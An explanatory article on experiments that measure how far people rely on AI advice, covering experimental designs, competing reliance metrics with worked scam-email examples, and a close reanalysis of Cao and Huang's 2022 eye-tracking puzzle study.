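# Do people rely on AI decisions more than on their own judgement? What reliance experiments measured

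## The claim and the experiments behind it

Many decisions that people once made alone now come with a suggestion from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A radiologist sees a region marked as suspicious, a loan officer sees a score, and someone at home asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor. In most of these cases the system gives advice and a person decides. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study what people do with the advice, which they call reliance.

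A common summary of reliance experiments is that people follow AI-generated decisions over their own judgement. For example, the review of earlier research in *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, states that users over-rely on AI advice even when it conflicts with their own assessment and with expert advice, and that they sometimes harm themselves and their partners as a result. One experiment behind such statements is described in a 2024 abstract by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, which appears in a research listing of the Social Science Research Council. They gave participants AI advice in an uncertain situation with money at stake, and reported that people followed it even against their own assessment.

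Stated that broadly, however, the claim covers three different comparisons:

- AI against the person's own judgement. When the two disagree, whose answer does the person finally give?
- AI against a human adviser. Does advice carry more weight when it comes from a machine than when it comes from another person?
- Reliance against accuracy. Does the person follow the AI more than its record of right and wrong answers warrants?

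Suppose, for example, that people sort e-mails into genuine messages and scams, and an AI tool labels each one. On 20 messages a person's first opinion differs from the tool's label, and on 6 of those the person switches to the label. The experimenter tells a comparable group that the same labels come from a colleague, and people in this group switch on only 3 of 20. People switched twice as often for the tool as for the colleague, yet they still kept their own answer in 14 of 20 cases. Evidence that people follow AI more than a human adviser therefore doesn't show that they follow it more than their own judgement.

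Neither figure shows whether people relied on the tool too much, because that depends on how often the tool was right. If it was right on 18 of the 20 disputed messages, the person who switched 6 times relied on it far too little. If it was right on only 2, at least 4 of the 6 switches were mistakes.

Press coverage of a crowd-counting study shows how easily the comparisons can be confused. About 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs, with suggestions from either an algorithm or a group of other people. The trade news site Electronics360 reported that as the crowds grew, participants became more likely to follow the algorithm "than count themselves", which reads as a finding about people's own judgement. But the researchers had compared two sources of advice. In Input's *Researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans*, they say people relied more on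 algorithmic advice "relative to social influence" as the task became harder.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a paper on lie detection, observes that computing researchers usually treat over-reliance as too much trust and do not measure it against an optimal level of use, although the term suggests a measured excess. That optimum is hard to work out. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) recounts an argument from research on automation that if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, the person does best to follow it always. This holds as long as the machine's errors have no pattern that the person could detect. Someone who always follows such a machine will also follow its rare mistakes, and a case-by-case tally will count each of those as over-reliance, although the person had no better policy available. If the errors do have a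 pattern, such as misjudging every message in a foreign language, a person can learn to spot them, and following the machine into those errors becomes a failure of judgement.

### How a reliance experiment works

Researchers begin with a task that has a known right answer, because otherwise they could not tell good reliance from bad. They then recruit participants, who are rarely experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, most from 2023 to 2025, and found that 20 used novices. The average study had about 309 participants.

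Fifteen of the 22 studies took their suggestions from an actual AI model. The other seven simulated one, using advice the experimenters had arranged in advance. Simulation lets experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong, and that choice limits what they can find. Participants cannot over-rely on advice that is always right or under-rely on advice that is always wrong. The rate of over-reliance in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to over-reliance on an AI system that is wrong more or less often.

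Each participant works through a series of cases, sees the AI's suggestion for each and gives a final answer, which the researchers score. Often another group does the same task without the AI, for comparison. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input. This literature is therefore mostly about taking advice and provides much less evidence on delegation, where a system acts and nobody reviews the result.

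The experiments differ most in when the advice appears. In the judge-advisor design, the participant (the "judge") answers first, then sees advice from a person or machine (the "advisor"), and then may revise the answer. Psychologists developed this design from the late 1980s to study advice between people. In the e-mail task, a participant marks a message as genuine, sees that the tool has labelled it a scam, and either changes the verdict or keeps it. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this sequence or a longer version of it. Four showed the advice together with the case and took a single answer. The counts overlap because some papers ran both designs.

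When participants see the advice at once, researchers cannot tell which answers it changed. Suppose a participant gives the same verdict as the tool on 80 messages out of 100. The participant may have changed 30 verdicts to match the tool, or may have reached all 80 alone. Comparison with a group working without the tool can show how far the advice moved people on average, but not which person changed which answer. Schemmer and colleagues argue for recording a first answer mainly because, without one, researchers cannot separate a person who recognised good advice from a person who already agreed with it. They also exclude every case in which the first answer and the advice coincide, because a person who held the same view throughout gives no sign of relying on either the advice or their own judgement.

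Recording a first answer has a drawback too, because it makes people think before they see the advice, which may change how they use it. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", a family of techniques that make people engage with a problem before they accept a suggestion, among the interventions that improved reliance. People who ask a chatbot a question have usually not written down an answer first, so the at-once design is closer to their situation, and the judge-advisor design may understate how readily they defer.

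### Reliance, trust and performance

The e-mail task can also illustrate the terms that researchers use for the results.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The observable use of an AI's advice in reaching a decision | A person deletes a message because the tool labelled it a scam |
| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that the AI will help when the outcome is uncertain | A person believes that the tool is good at catching scams |
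| Over-reliance | Following AI advice that is wrong | A person replies to a scam that the tool labelled genuine |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI advice that is right | A person ignores a correct scam label and pays a false invoice |
| Appropriate reliance | Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case | A person accepts a correct scam label but overrules the tool when it flags a real letter from the bank |
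| Augmentation | A person with AI performs better than the person alone | A person sorts 70 of 100 messages correctly alone and 80 with the tool |
| Synergy | A person with AI performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone | A person sorts 70 correctly alone, the tool 85, and the two together 90 |

Trust and reliance often go together, and many writers use the words interchangeably. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the usual distinction that trust is a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may rely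 on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A survey in which people report high trust in AI is therefore weak evidence about what they do with its advice, and an experiment in which they follow the advice does not establish that they trust it.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word for any reliance on language models beyond what their capabilities warrant, including handing over decisions that people ought to keep. The narrower definition in the table fits the experiments better, but one case is hard to classify. A person might wrongly judge a scam to be genuine, see the tool make the same mistake, and keep their verdict. Under an older convention that considers only the advice and the final answer, this counts as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because the advice did not change the person's mind. Two teams could therefore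 report different amounts of over-reliance from the same answers.

Augmentation and synergy both describe performance, but against different baselines. In the e-mail example, a person who rises from 70 correct answers to 80 with the tool shows augmentation, but not synergy, because the tool alone would have scored 85. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams mean synergy, because otherwise they would simply use the better of the two. Many experiments nevertheless test only for augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and found augmentation on average, but no synergy.

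### How a study of eye gaze became a citation for over-reliance

Other papers on this subject cite the experiment in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making* (Cao and Huang, 2022). *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) introduces its experiment on AI-generated news by noting that concerns about over-reliance on AI have been increasing rapidly, and cites Cao and Huang's paper among four works that support this. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), a paper on detecting deepfakes (synthetic media that pass for real), cites it for the milder point that people's dependence on AI is a key part of how well AI-assisted decisions turn out.

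Neither citation credits Cao and Huang with showing that people prefer an AI's decision to their own. But a reader can easily mistake a reference about concern over over-reliance for evidence that people over-rely, especially when it is listed beside experiments that did test for it, such as the one by Klingbeil and colleagues. When Fu and Hanaki revised their paper in February 2026, they kept the remark about growing concern, citing Schemmer's and Klingbeil's papers, and dropped the reference to Cao and Huang.

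In their 2022 paper, Cao and Huang tested whether the time a person spends looking at an AI's suggestion could serve as a live signal of reliance, so that a future system might adjust its help while the person is still working. They tracked participants' eyes as they solved spatial puzzles, and their main finding was a positive correlation between looking at the suggestion and agreeing with it. They state in the introduction that users frequently over-rely and under-rely on AI, but they cite earlier studies for both claims. The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people prefer advice from a machine. Cao and Huang also stress in the abstract that participants kept their agency when the task was easy and when the AI performed badly or inconsistently, which fits poorly with how others have used the paper.

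The wider body of experiments supports three main readings. The first is that people defer to AI too readily. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that chatbots' fluent, confident language makes wrong answers harder to notice. The second is that people hold too closely to their first opinion and give good advice too little weight, whether it comes from a machine or another person. The third is that reliance mostly depends on the AI's accuracy and the effort of checking it, so people accept a suggestion when the system has usually been right or when checking would be more trouble than a mistake.

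## How reliance is measured

The same answers can look like deference, stubbornness or good judgement, depending on which measure researchers report. Suppose a person and an AI tool each label 100 messages as scam or genuine. The tool gets 80 right. The person answers first and gets 70 right, then sees the tool's labels and may change any answer. Because there are only two labels, the person and the tool agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. This happens on 70 messages, and they disagree on the other 30.

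Person A and Person B give the same first answers and then use the advice differently. Neither changes an answer that matches the tool's.

| First answers | Messages | Person A switches to the tool's label | Person B switches to the tool's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

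Person A finishes with 82 right answers: 60 that both person and tool had right from the start, 18 corrected with the tool's help, and 4 kept against its advice. Person B finishes with 78. Both beat the 70 they got right alone, which is called augmentation, but only Person A also beats the tool's 80, which is called synergy. Researchers commonly describe results like these with the following measures.

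| Measure | Formula | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 94% | 94% |
| Switch rate | Disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements | 80% | 80% |
| Share of wrong advice followed | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice | 80% | 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected to match the AI's ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right | 90% | 80% |
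| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers in disagreements ÷ all disagreements | 73% | 60% |

### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the easiest of these measures to obtain, because researchers can compute it without a first answer or the right answer. But it includes agreement that the advice didn't cause. Persons A and B both match the tool on 94 messages, although they matched it on 70 before they saw any labels.

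The switch rate excludes those 70 cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance this way, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and treat it as undefined when the two agree. The switch rate most directly measures whose judgement prevails when a person and an AI disagree. It is less suited to comparing groups, because people with different skills disagree with the AI about different cases. A novice may disagree with the AI about easy messages that an expert labels correctly at once, so their switch rates would be based on different messages.

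Neither rate distinguishes Person A from Person B, because each overruled the tool six times and neither rate depends on who was right. Overruling a wrong label adds one right answer to the tool's 80, and overruling a right label subtracts one. Person A rejected four wrong labels and two right ones, for a score of 82. Person B rejected two wrong labels and four right ones, for a score of 78.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. When people agree with an AI more often than the AI is right, their final accuracy can be above or below the AI's by as much as the share of cases in which they overrule it. At 94% agreement the difference can be up to 6 points either way, and at 85% up to 15. The rule also sets a minimum level of agreement for being more accurate than the AI alone. Someone who agrees with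 an 80% accurate tool on fewer than 60 messages in 100 cannot beat it, however well they choose which labels to reject. An experiment that reports only that some feature raised agreement therefore doesn't show whether decisions got better or worse.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. This rate bears directly on harm, and measuring it doesn't require people to answer before they see the advice. Person A, the one who outperforms the tool, still follows it on 16 of the 20 messages it mislabels. On its own, that 80% looks like blind deference.

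There are two reasons for this. First, on 10 of the 16 messages Person A had already made the same mistake, so the tool changed nothing. Second, the measure leaves out the 80 messages on which the tool was right, where Person A rejected its label only twice. A person can therefore follow wrong advice at a high rate and still achieve synergy, so long as they reject more wrong suggestions than right ones. A person who rejected every suggestion would follow no wrong advice but would score 20.

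A person's over-reliance rate also depends on which total researchers divide by. The 80% above is a share of all 20 messages with wrong labels. If we count only the 10 of those that Person A first got right, the rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review defines over-reliance as right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements, which gives 6 out of 30, or 20%. Readers who compare rates across papers therefore have to check which base each one used.

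Guo and colleagues found published experiments in which two ways of judging reliance contradict each other, as they do for Person B. Person B scored 78 and would have scored 80 by accepting every label, which suggests under-reliance. But 18 of Person B's 22 mistakes came from accepting wrong labels and only 4 from rejecting right ones, which counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with the best result that the available information allowed.

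Splitting the results by whether the AI was right can also show whether a higher overall score means that people got better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice based on more than one kind of input, with and without written explanations. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

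### Two shares instead of one

Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring two kinds of success separately. Relative AI reliance is how often people corrected their answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a person who judged every disagreement correctly would score 1 on each.

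These two measures, together with the counts of cases, determine the final score. In the scam example, the score is 60, plus 20 times relative AI reliance, plus 10 times relative self-reliance. For Person A that is 60 + 18 + 4 = 82. The two measures also distinguish good switches from bad ones, which the switch rate does not. Person B switched to the tool's label in 80% of disagreements when the label was right and in 80% when it was wrong, so B was no better than chance at separating good advice from bad. Person A switched in 90% of disagreements when the tool was right and in 60% when it was wrong, and this difference accounts for all of A's advantage over B.

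Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures in an online experiment published in 2023. They recruited 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed the data from 199. Each participant classified 16 reviews. After each one, they saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The AI was a support vector machine, a classification method much older and simpler than today's language models. It was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw highlights on the words in the review that had most influenced it.

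| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.59% | 71.87% | 55.50% | 53.94% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.87% | 69.45% | 53.85% | 56.30% |

In the first row, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about three times out of ten, whether it was right or wrong. They corrected 29.59% of their wrong answers and gave up 28.13% of their right ones, keeping 71.87%. This looks more like a general reluctance to switch than skill at detecting errors, and because the AI was right only half the time, the reluctance did them little harm. Schemmer and colleagues instead read the row as a sign that participants were good at resisting wrong advice and poor at accepting right advice.

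The highlighted words appear to have helped somewhat. Participants who saw them switched to right advice in about 39% of cases and to wrong advice in about 31%, although the rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Their final accuracy was not significantly better than their accuracy without the AI's advice, so the group did not achieve synergy.

The two shares can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that highlight features of a case with explanations that present examples. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with highlighted features alone. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. Together, these results suggest that examples made people more willing to follow the AI in general,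 including when they should not have. Reporting only the first result would have made examples look like an improvement. Both ranges are wide, so the estimates are imprecise.

That imprecision arises partly because each share includes few cases. In the hotel experiment, each participant received right advice on eight reviews and wrong advice on eight. Someone who is right a little over half the time would at first be wrong on three or four of the eight reviews with right advice, and their relative AI reliance would be based on only those reviews. The two shares also leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake from the start, so a hospital that wants to know how many errors get through would need to count those separately.

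Some researchers prefer a single figure, accuracy after initial disagreement. In the scam example, Person A scores 73% and Person B 60%, while someone who always followed the tool would score 67%. The measure ranks the two people correctly and shows that Person A did better than they would have by always following the tool, while Person B did worse. It can't show whether a low score comes from switching too often or too rarely.

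### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a quantity, such as a price or a date, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a homeowner expects a repair to take 10 days, an AI tool predicts 20, and the homeowner settles on 14. The weight given to the advice is (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the homeowner ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it entirely. Logg, Minson and Moore used this measure in their 2019 work on algorithm appreciation. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would give 2.5 in this example.

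Because the measure captures partial influence, it is more sensitive than a count of switches. However, it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. If the homeowner estimates 19 days, is advised 20 and settles on 22, the weight is 3. A mean weight of 0.5 could describe a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice, or one in which half the people ignored it and half copied it. The weight also doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it doesn't measure whether people moved too far or not far enough.

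### Disagreement over appropriate reliance

Researchers choose different measures because they disagree about what good reliance is. In a review of 22 studies published in April 2026, Raees and Papangelis found three competing notions of it.

Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, in which only the advice and the final answer matter. Another ten took what it calls the appropriateness view, Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which requires a first answer. The remaining two took the dominance view, in which researchers ask whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

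Papers use different terms for the same behaviour. When someone corrects a wrong answer by accepting a correct AI label, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' terms, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. "Over-reliance" therefore means a mistake in most papers but can describe a gain in others.

Schemmer and colleagues count a person's reliance as appropriate overall only if the person with AI performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is the same as synergy. Person A passes that test despite following four-fifths of the tool's wrong advice, but the participants in the hotel experiment do not.

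The 22 studies in the review also differed in what they measured. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a measure of over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, and nine relative self-reliance. Eight reported agreement rates, eight reported switch rates, and one used weight of advice. These figures come from the more careful part of the literature, because Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

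Eight studies reported under-reliance and 13 reported over-reliance. An experiment that counts only how often people accept wrong advice can't show that they rejected advice they should have taken. The impression that people defer too much to AI may therefore come partly from what researchers have chosen to count.

### Experiments that record no first answer

In a concurrent design, people see the AI's advice together with the case. Researchers then can't compute a switch rate, a weight of advice or Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures, because all of these require an answer the person gave before seeing the advice.

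A concurrent experiment can still show how often people accept wrong advice from an AI, but not how often they would have been right without it. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, in a yes-or-no task, the amount of right and wrong advice people accepted and rejected can be calculated from three figures: the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy. For Person A these are 80%, 94% and 82%, which means that A accepted 78 right labels and 16 wrong ones, and rejected 2 right labels and 4 wrong ones. But the three figures can't be used to work out how many of the accepted answers A would have given without help, which was 60 of the 78 right ones and 10 of the 16 wrong ones.

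Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, tried to recover the missing information statistically. Their participants sorted blurred or noisy images into 16 categories, sometimes alone and sometimes with suggestions from one of three image classifiers, which were on average less accurate than people, as accurate, or more accurate. From the unaided rounds the researchers estimated how likely each person was to classify each image correctly. They then assumed that a person who already agrees with the AI keeps the answer, and that a person who disagrees switches with some probability. When the AI is right, this gives:

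chance of a right final answer = chance of being right alone + chance of being wrong alone × chance of switching

The only unknown is the chance of switching. On the 80 messages that the tool labels correctly, Person A would be right on 60 (75%) alone and is right on 78 (97.5%) with the tool. The chance of switching must then be 22.5 ÷ 25, or 90%, which is A's true figure. The full model also lets the chance of switching vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the type of classifier. Tejeda and colleagues checked it against a separate experiment in which participants did give a first answer, and the inferred pattern of switching closely followed the observed one.

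The method assumes that people form their own opinion before they use the advice. Someone who reads the AI's answer first and then looks for reasons to accept it has no earlier opinion to switch from. The estimated chance of switching may still predict what this person does, but it would not describe how they decided.

Asking participants for a first answer is also an imperfect way to measure reliance, because it can change their behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor their second decision on the first, and *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that any resulting drop in over-reliance may come with more under-reliance.

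### Questionnaires, gaze and conversations

Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also asked participants about their trust, their confidence or how useful they found the AI. These answers are easy to collect but only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. In the hotel experiment, relative AI reliance was nine points higher among participants who saw highlighted words, but their average trust was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.45 in the other group.

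Cao and Huang tested eye tracking, another indirect measure. Its weakness is that people look for a long time both at suggestions they are absorbing and at suggestions they doubt. For chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking whether users click on sources or ask follow-up questions. Frequent reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual measures show no problem, although people who already know a subject have less need to check.

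The standard measures also fit chatbots poorly, because most assume one suggestion, one decision and one right answer. If a user accepts a chatbot's argument for one option but then chooses the other, it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's wording remains in a user's final text, and how this changes over a conversation. That would capture partial adoption, but it has the same weakness as the agreement rate, because the user might have written some of those sentences anyway.

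*Offloading Score* (2026) measures reliance by comparing how people work with an AI to how the work would otherwise have gone. The researchers tested the score against how well users could later answer questions about the system concerned, because people who hand over more of the work should remember less of it. The correlation was negative, as expected, but weak, at −0.145 compared with −0.101 for the best existing measure. Some people who used the tool for learning relied on it heavily and still remembered a good deal, and for them the researchers could not say at what level reliance became excessive.

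## What Cao and Huang measured in 2022

Cao and Huang, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, measured reliance in three ways within one experiment, and the three measures gave different results. The experiment, published in November 2022, did not use a chatbot. The researchers told participants that they would work with an AI agent, but set the accuracy of its suggestions by hand, as Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, a second analysis of the same data. The results therefore show how people treat suggestions that are labelled "AI" and are right at a rate the researchers chose.

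### The puzzles and the simulated AI

Each puzzle showed a picture of a structure built from 15 coloured cubes. Participants had to work out how it would look from above or below, and answered by clicking squares on a 4 by 4 grid to change their colours. The correct answer always had nine coloured squares and seven white ones, but participants didn't know this. The researchers filled in the top right corner in advance to show which way round the answer should go.

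In a practice round without the AI, participants got 99% of the squares right in the view from above but only 49% in the view from below, which requires an extra mental rotation.

Cao and Huang recruited 42 people through posters, newsletters and student mailing lists. The average age was about 24. Each person received a $10 gift card, and the top 5% of performers could earn $5 more. Two people left early, and the eye tracker lost track of five others' gaze on more than half of their puzzles, which left 35. Each of them solved ten puzzles, alternating between easy and hard. Three of the 350 solved puzzles had unusable gaze data, so the analysis covers 347.

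The software assigned each participant at random to one of three versions of the AI:

- The perfect AI (14 people) got every square right in all ten puzzles.
- The slightly flawed AI (10 people) got one square wrong in four of the ten puzzles, so 97.5% of its squares were right.
- The poor AI (11 people) got at least four squares wrong in every puzzle, and 49.4% of its squares were right overall.

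Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which version was in use. Participants received no outcome feedback, so they had to judge the AI from its suggestions alone.

The suggestion appeared on a second grid beside the participant's own, but only after the participant had clicked four different squares, about halfway through a correct answer. The researchers wanted people to form an opinion before they saw the advice, as in a judge-advisor design. But participants had not given a complete first answer by then, and the 2022 paper reports no switch rate.

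### What each measure showed

The first measure was the agreement rate, the share of squares in a participant's final grid that matched the AI's, so 12 matches out of 16 scored 75%. For the second, self-reported reliance, participants rated the sentence "I relied on the AI suggestion in the previous task" after each puzzle, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The third was gaze share, the time a participant spent looking at the AI's suggestion as a fraction of the time they spent looking at any part of the task. Participants also rated their trust in the suggestion from 1 to 7.

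| | Perfect AI | Slightly flawed AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's squares that were right | 100% | 97.5% | 49.4% |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| Self-reported reliance (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 3.58 | 2.53 |
| Self-reported trust (1 to 7) | 6.19 | 4.29 | 2.30 |
| Participants' final accuracy | 98% | 90% | 84% |

Cao and Huang predicted that people would rely on the AI less when it was less accurate, and concluded that their results supported this. The agreement rate is weak evidence for it, because agreement would fall steeply even if nobody relied on the AI. Someone who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle perfectly would agree with the three versions on 100%, 97.5% and 49.4% of squares. The self-reports are better evidence, because a person who never used the suggestions would have no reason to rate their reliance higher with one version than with another.

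Participants noticed the differences in quality although nobody told them the right answers. The easy puzzles probably helped, because people could solve those almost perfectly and see when the suggestion was wrong. Every second puzzle gave them another chance to check. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has no easy questions like these.

The slightly flawed AI made four mistakes in 160 squares, and its average trust rating was nearly two points below that of the perfect AI. People who worked with the perfect AI rated their trust in it at 6.19 but their reliance on it at 4.68, which suggests that many of them believed its suggestions were right and still did much of the work themselves.

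A second prediction was that people would rely on the AI more when the puzzle was harder. It rested partly on the crowd-counting study in which people leaned more on an algorithm as the crowds grew. Here the measures disagreed:

- The agreement rate showed no significant difference between easy and hard puzzles overall. With the slightly flawed AI, people agreed less on the hard puzzles (83%) than on the easy ones (96%).
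- Self-reported reliance was higher on hard puzzles, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).
- Gaze share was higher on hard puzzles, at 17% against 13%, and this difference was significant.

The researchers concluded that they didn't have enough evidence for the prediction. Agreement was a poor test here too, for the same reason.

The difference in gaze between hard and easy puzzles arose in the first half of the time after the suggestion appeared, when people spent 17% of their viewing time on the suggestion in hard puzzles and 9% in easy ones. In the second half, both figures were about 17%. This pattern fits what participants wrote about their strategies. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI, 18 said that they solved the puzzle first and then compared their answer with the suggestion. Someone who does this on an easy puzzle has little reason to look at the suggestion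 until the end.

### How strong the link with gaze was

The abstract reports a "strong positive correlation" between gaze share and both agreement and self-reported reliance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Psychologists usually call about 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The paper gives these coefficients:

| Correlation of gaze share with | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles |
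|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Self-reported reliance | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

By that convention, the link with agreement is small and the link with self-reported reliance is medium. With a correlation of 0.19, gaze share accounts for less than 4% of the variation in agreement. The word "strong" may refer to statistical significance, which concerns whether a correlation differs from zero, not its size. The significance is also less certain than it looks, because the tests treat about 170 puzzles of each kind as separate observations. The puzzles came from 35 people, and results from the same person tend to be similar.

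Cao and Huang had also expected people who trusted the AI more to look at it for longer, but they found no evidence of this. They suggest that reliance is how much a person thinks the AI contributed to the answer, while trust has more to do with emotion and willingness to use the AI.

Gaze also barely changed with the quality of the AI, which is a more serious problem for using it to measure reliance. Participants spent 12% to 13% of their viewing time on the suggestion soon after it appeared, whichever version they had. Later the share was 18% with the perfect AI and the slightly flawed one, and 14% with the poor one, but the overall difference between versions was not significant. Self-reported reliance, by contrast, nearly halved between the perfect AI and the poor one.

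The researchers use the "gaze cascade", a theory from research on visual preference, to explain the link between looking and agreeing. According to the theory, looking at an option makes people like it more, and liking it makes them look longer, until they choose it. A simpler possible explanation is that copying a coloured grid requires looking back at it repeatedly, so gaze would rise with agreement even if looking had no effect on preference. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers didn't control how long people looked.

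### Did participants follow the AI over their own judgement?

The poor AI is the best test of whether people defer to bad advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support for industrial tasks, notes that there is no agreed normal rate of acceptance. One sign of excessive reliance it lists is that people accept a system's suggestions more often than the system is right. By that standard, the group with the poor AI relied on it slightly too much. Participants agreed with it on 55% of squares, while a perfect solver would have agreed on 49%, a difference of less than one square per puzzle.

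Some of that gap must come from participants' own errors, which would sometimes match the AI's by chance. The averages also allow a rough estimate of how often people ended up with the AI's mistakes, although Cao and Huang didn't calculate one. For every 100 squares in this group, the AI was right on 49 and wrong on 51, while participants matched it on 55 and were right on 84.

The AI was right on only 49 squares, so at least 6 of the 55 matches were on squares where it was wrong. At most 11 were. If 11 were, the other 44 matches would have been correct, and the other 40 of participants' 84 correct answers would have been on squares where the AI was wrong. Those 40 and the 11 matches already account for all 51 of the AI's mistakes.

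Participants' final answers therefore matched the AI on 12% to 22% of the squares it got wrong, and on at least 90% of the squares it got right. These limits are approximate because the paper's averages are rounded. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* describes a second sign of excessive reliance, accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones, but these participants matched the right ones far more often. The figures combine easy and hard puzzles, though, and people may have copied more mistakes on the hard ones, where their final accuracy with the poor AI was lower.

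| Participants' accuracy | Practice without AI | Perfect AI | Slightly flawed AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | 99% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Hard puzzles | 49% | 98% | 84% | 75% |

The poorly performing AI did little harm on easy puzzles. People who could solve the puzzle mostly kept their own answer, which Cao and Huang cite as evidence that participants neither blindly followed nor ignored the AI.

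On hard puzzles, people used the perfect AI heavily. Their accuracy was 49% in unaided practice and 98% with the AI, which is hard to explain unless many of them took squares from its suggestions. This is the paper's closest result to people following an AI over their own judgement, but over-reliance was impossible because the AI was always right. People were right to use it, since they got half the squares wrong alone and its suggestions had been right on every easy puzzle.

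Someone who clicked nothing would get 8 of the 16 squares right, or 50%, because seven squares are white in the correct answer and the researchers had already filled in the corner. People's 49% accuracy on the hard practice puzzle and the poor AI's 49.4% are therefore no better than an untouched grid, and neither shows that half the puzzle was solved. If the poor AI's suggestions had about as many coloured squares as the correct answer, an untouched grid would also have matched them on roughly half the squares, so an agreement rate of 55% is weak evidence that people followed them.

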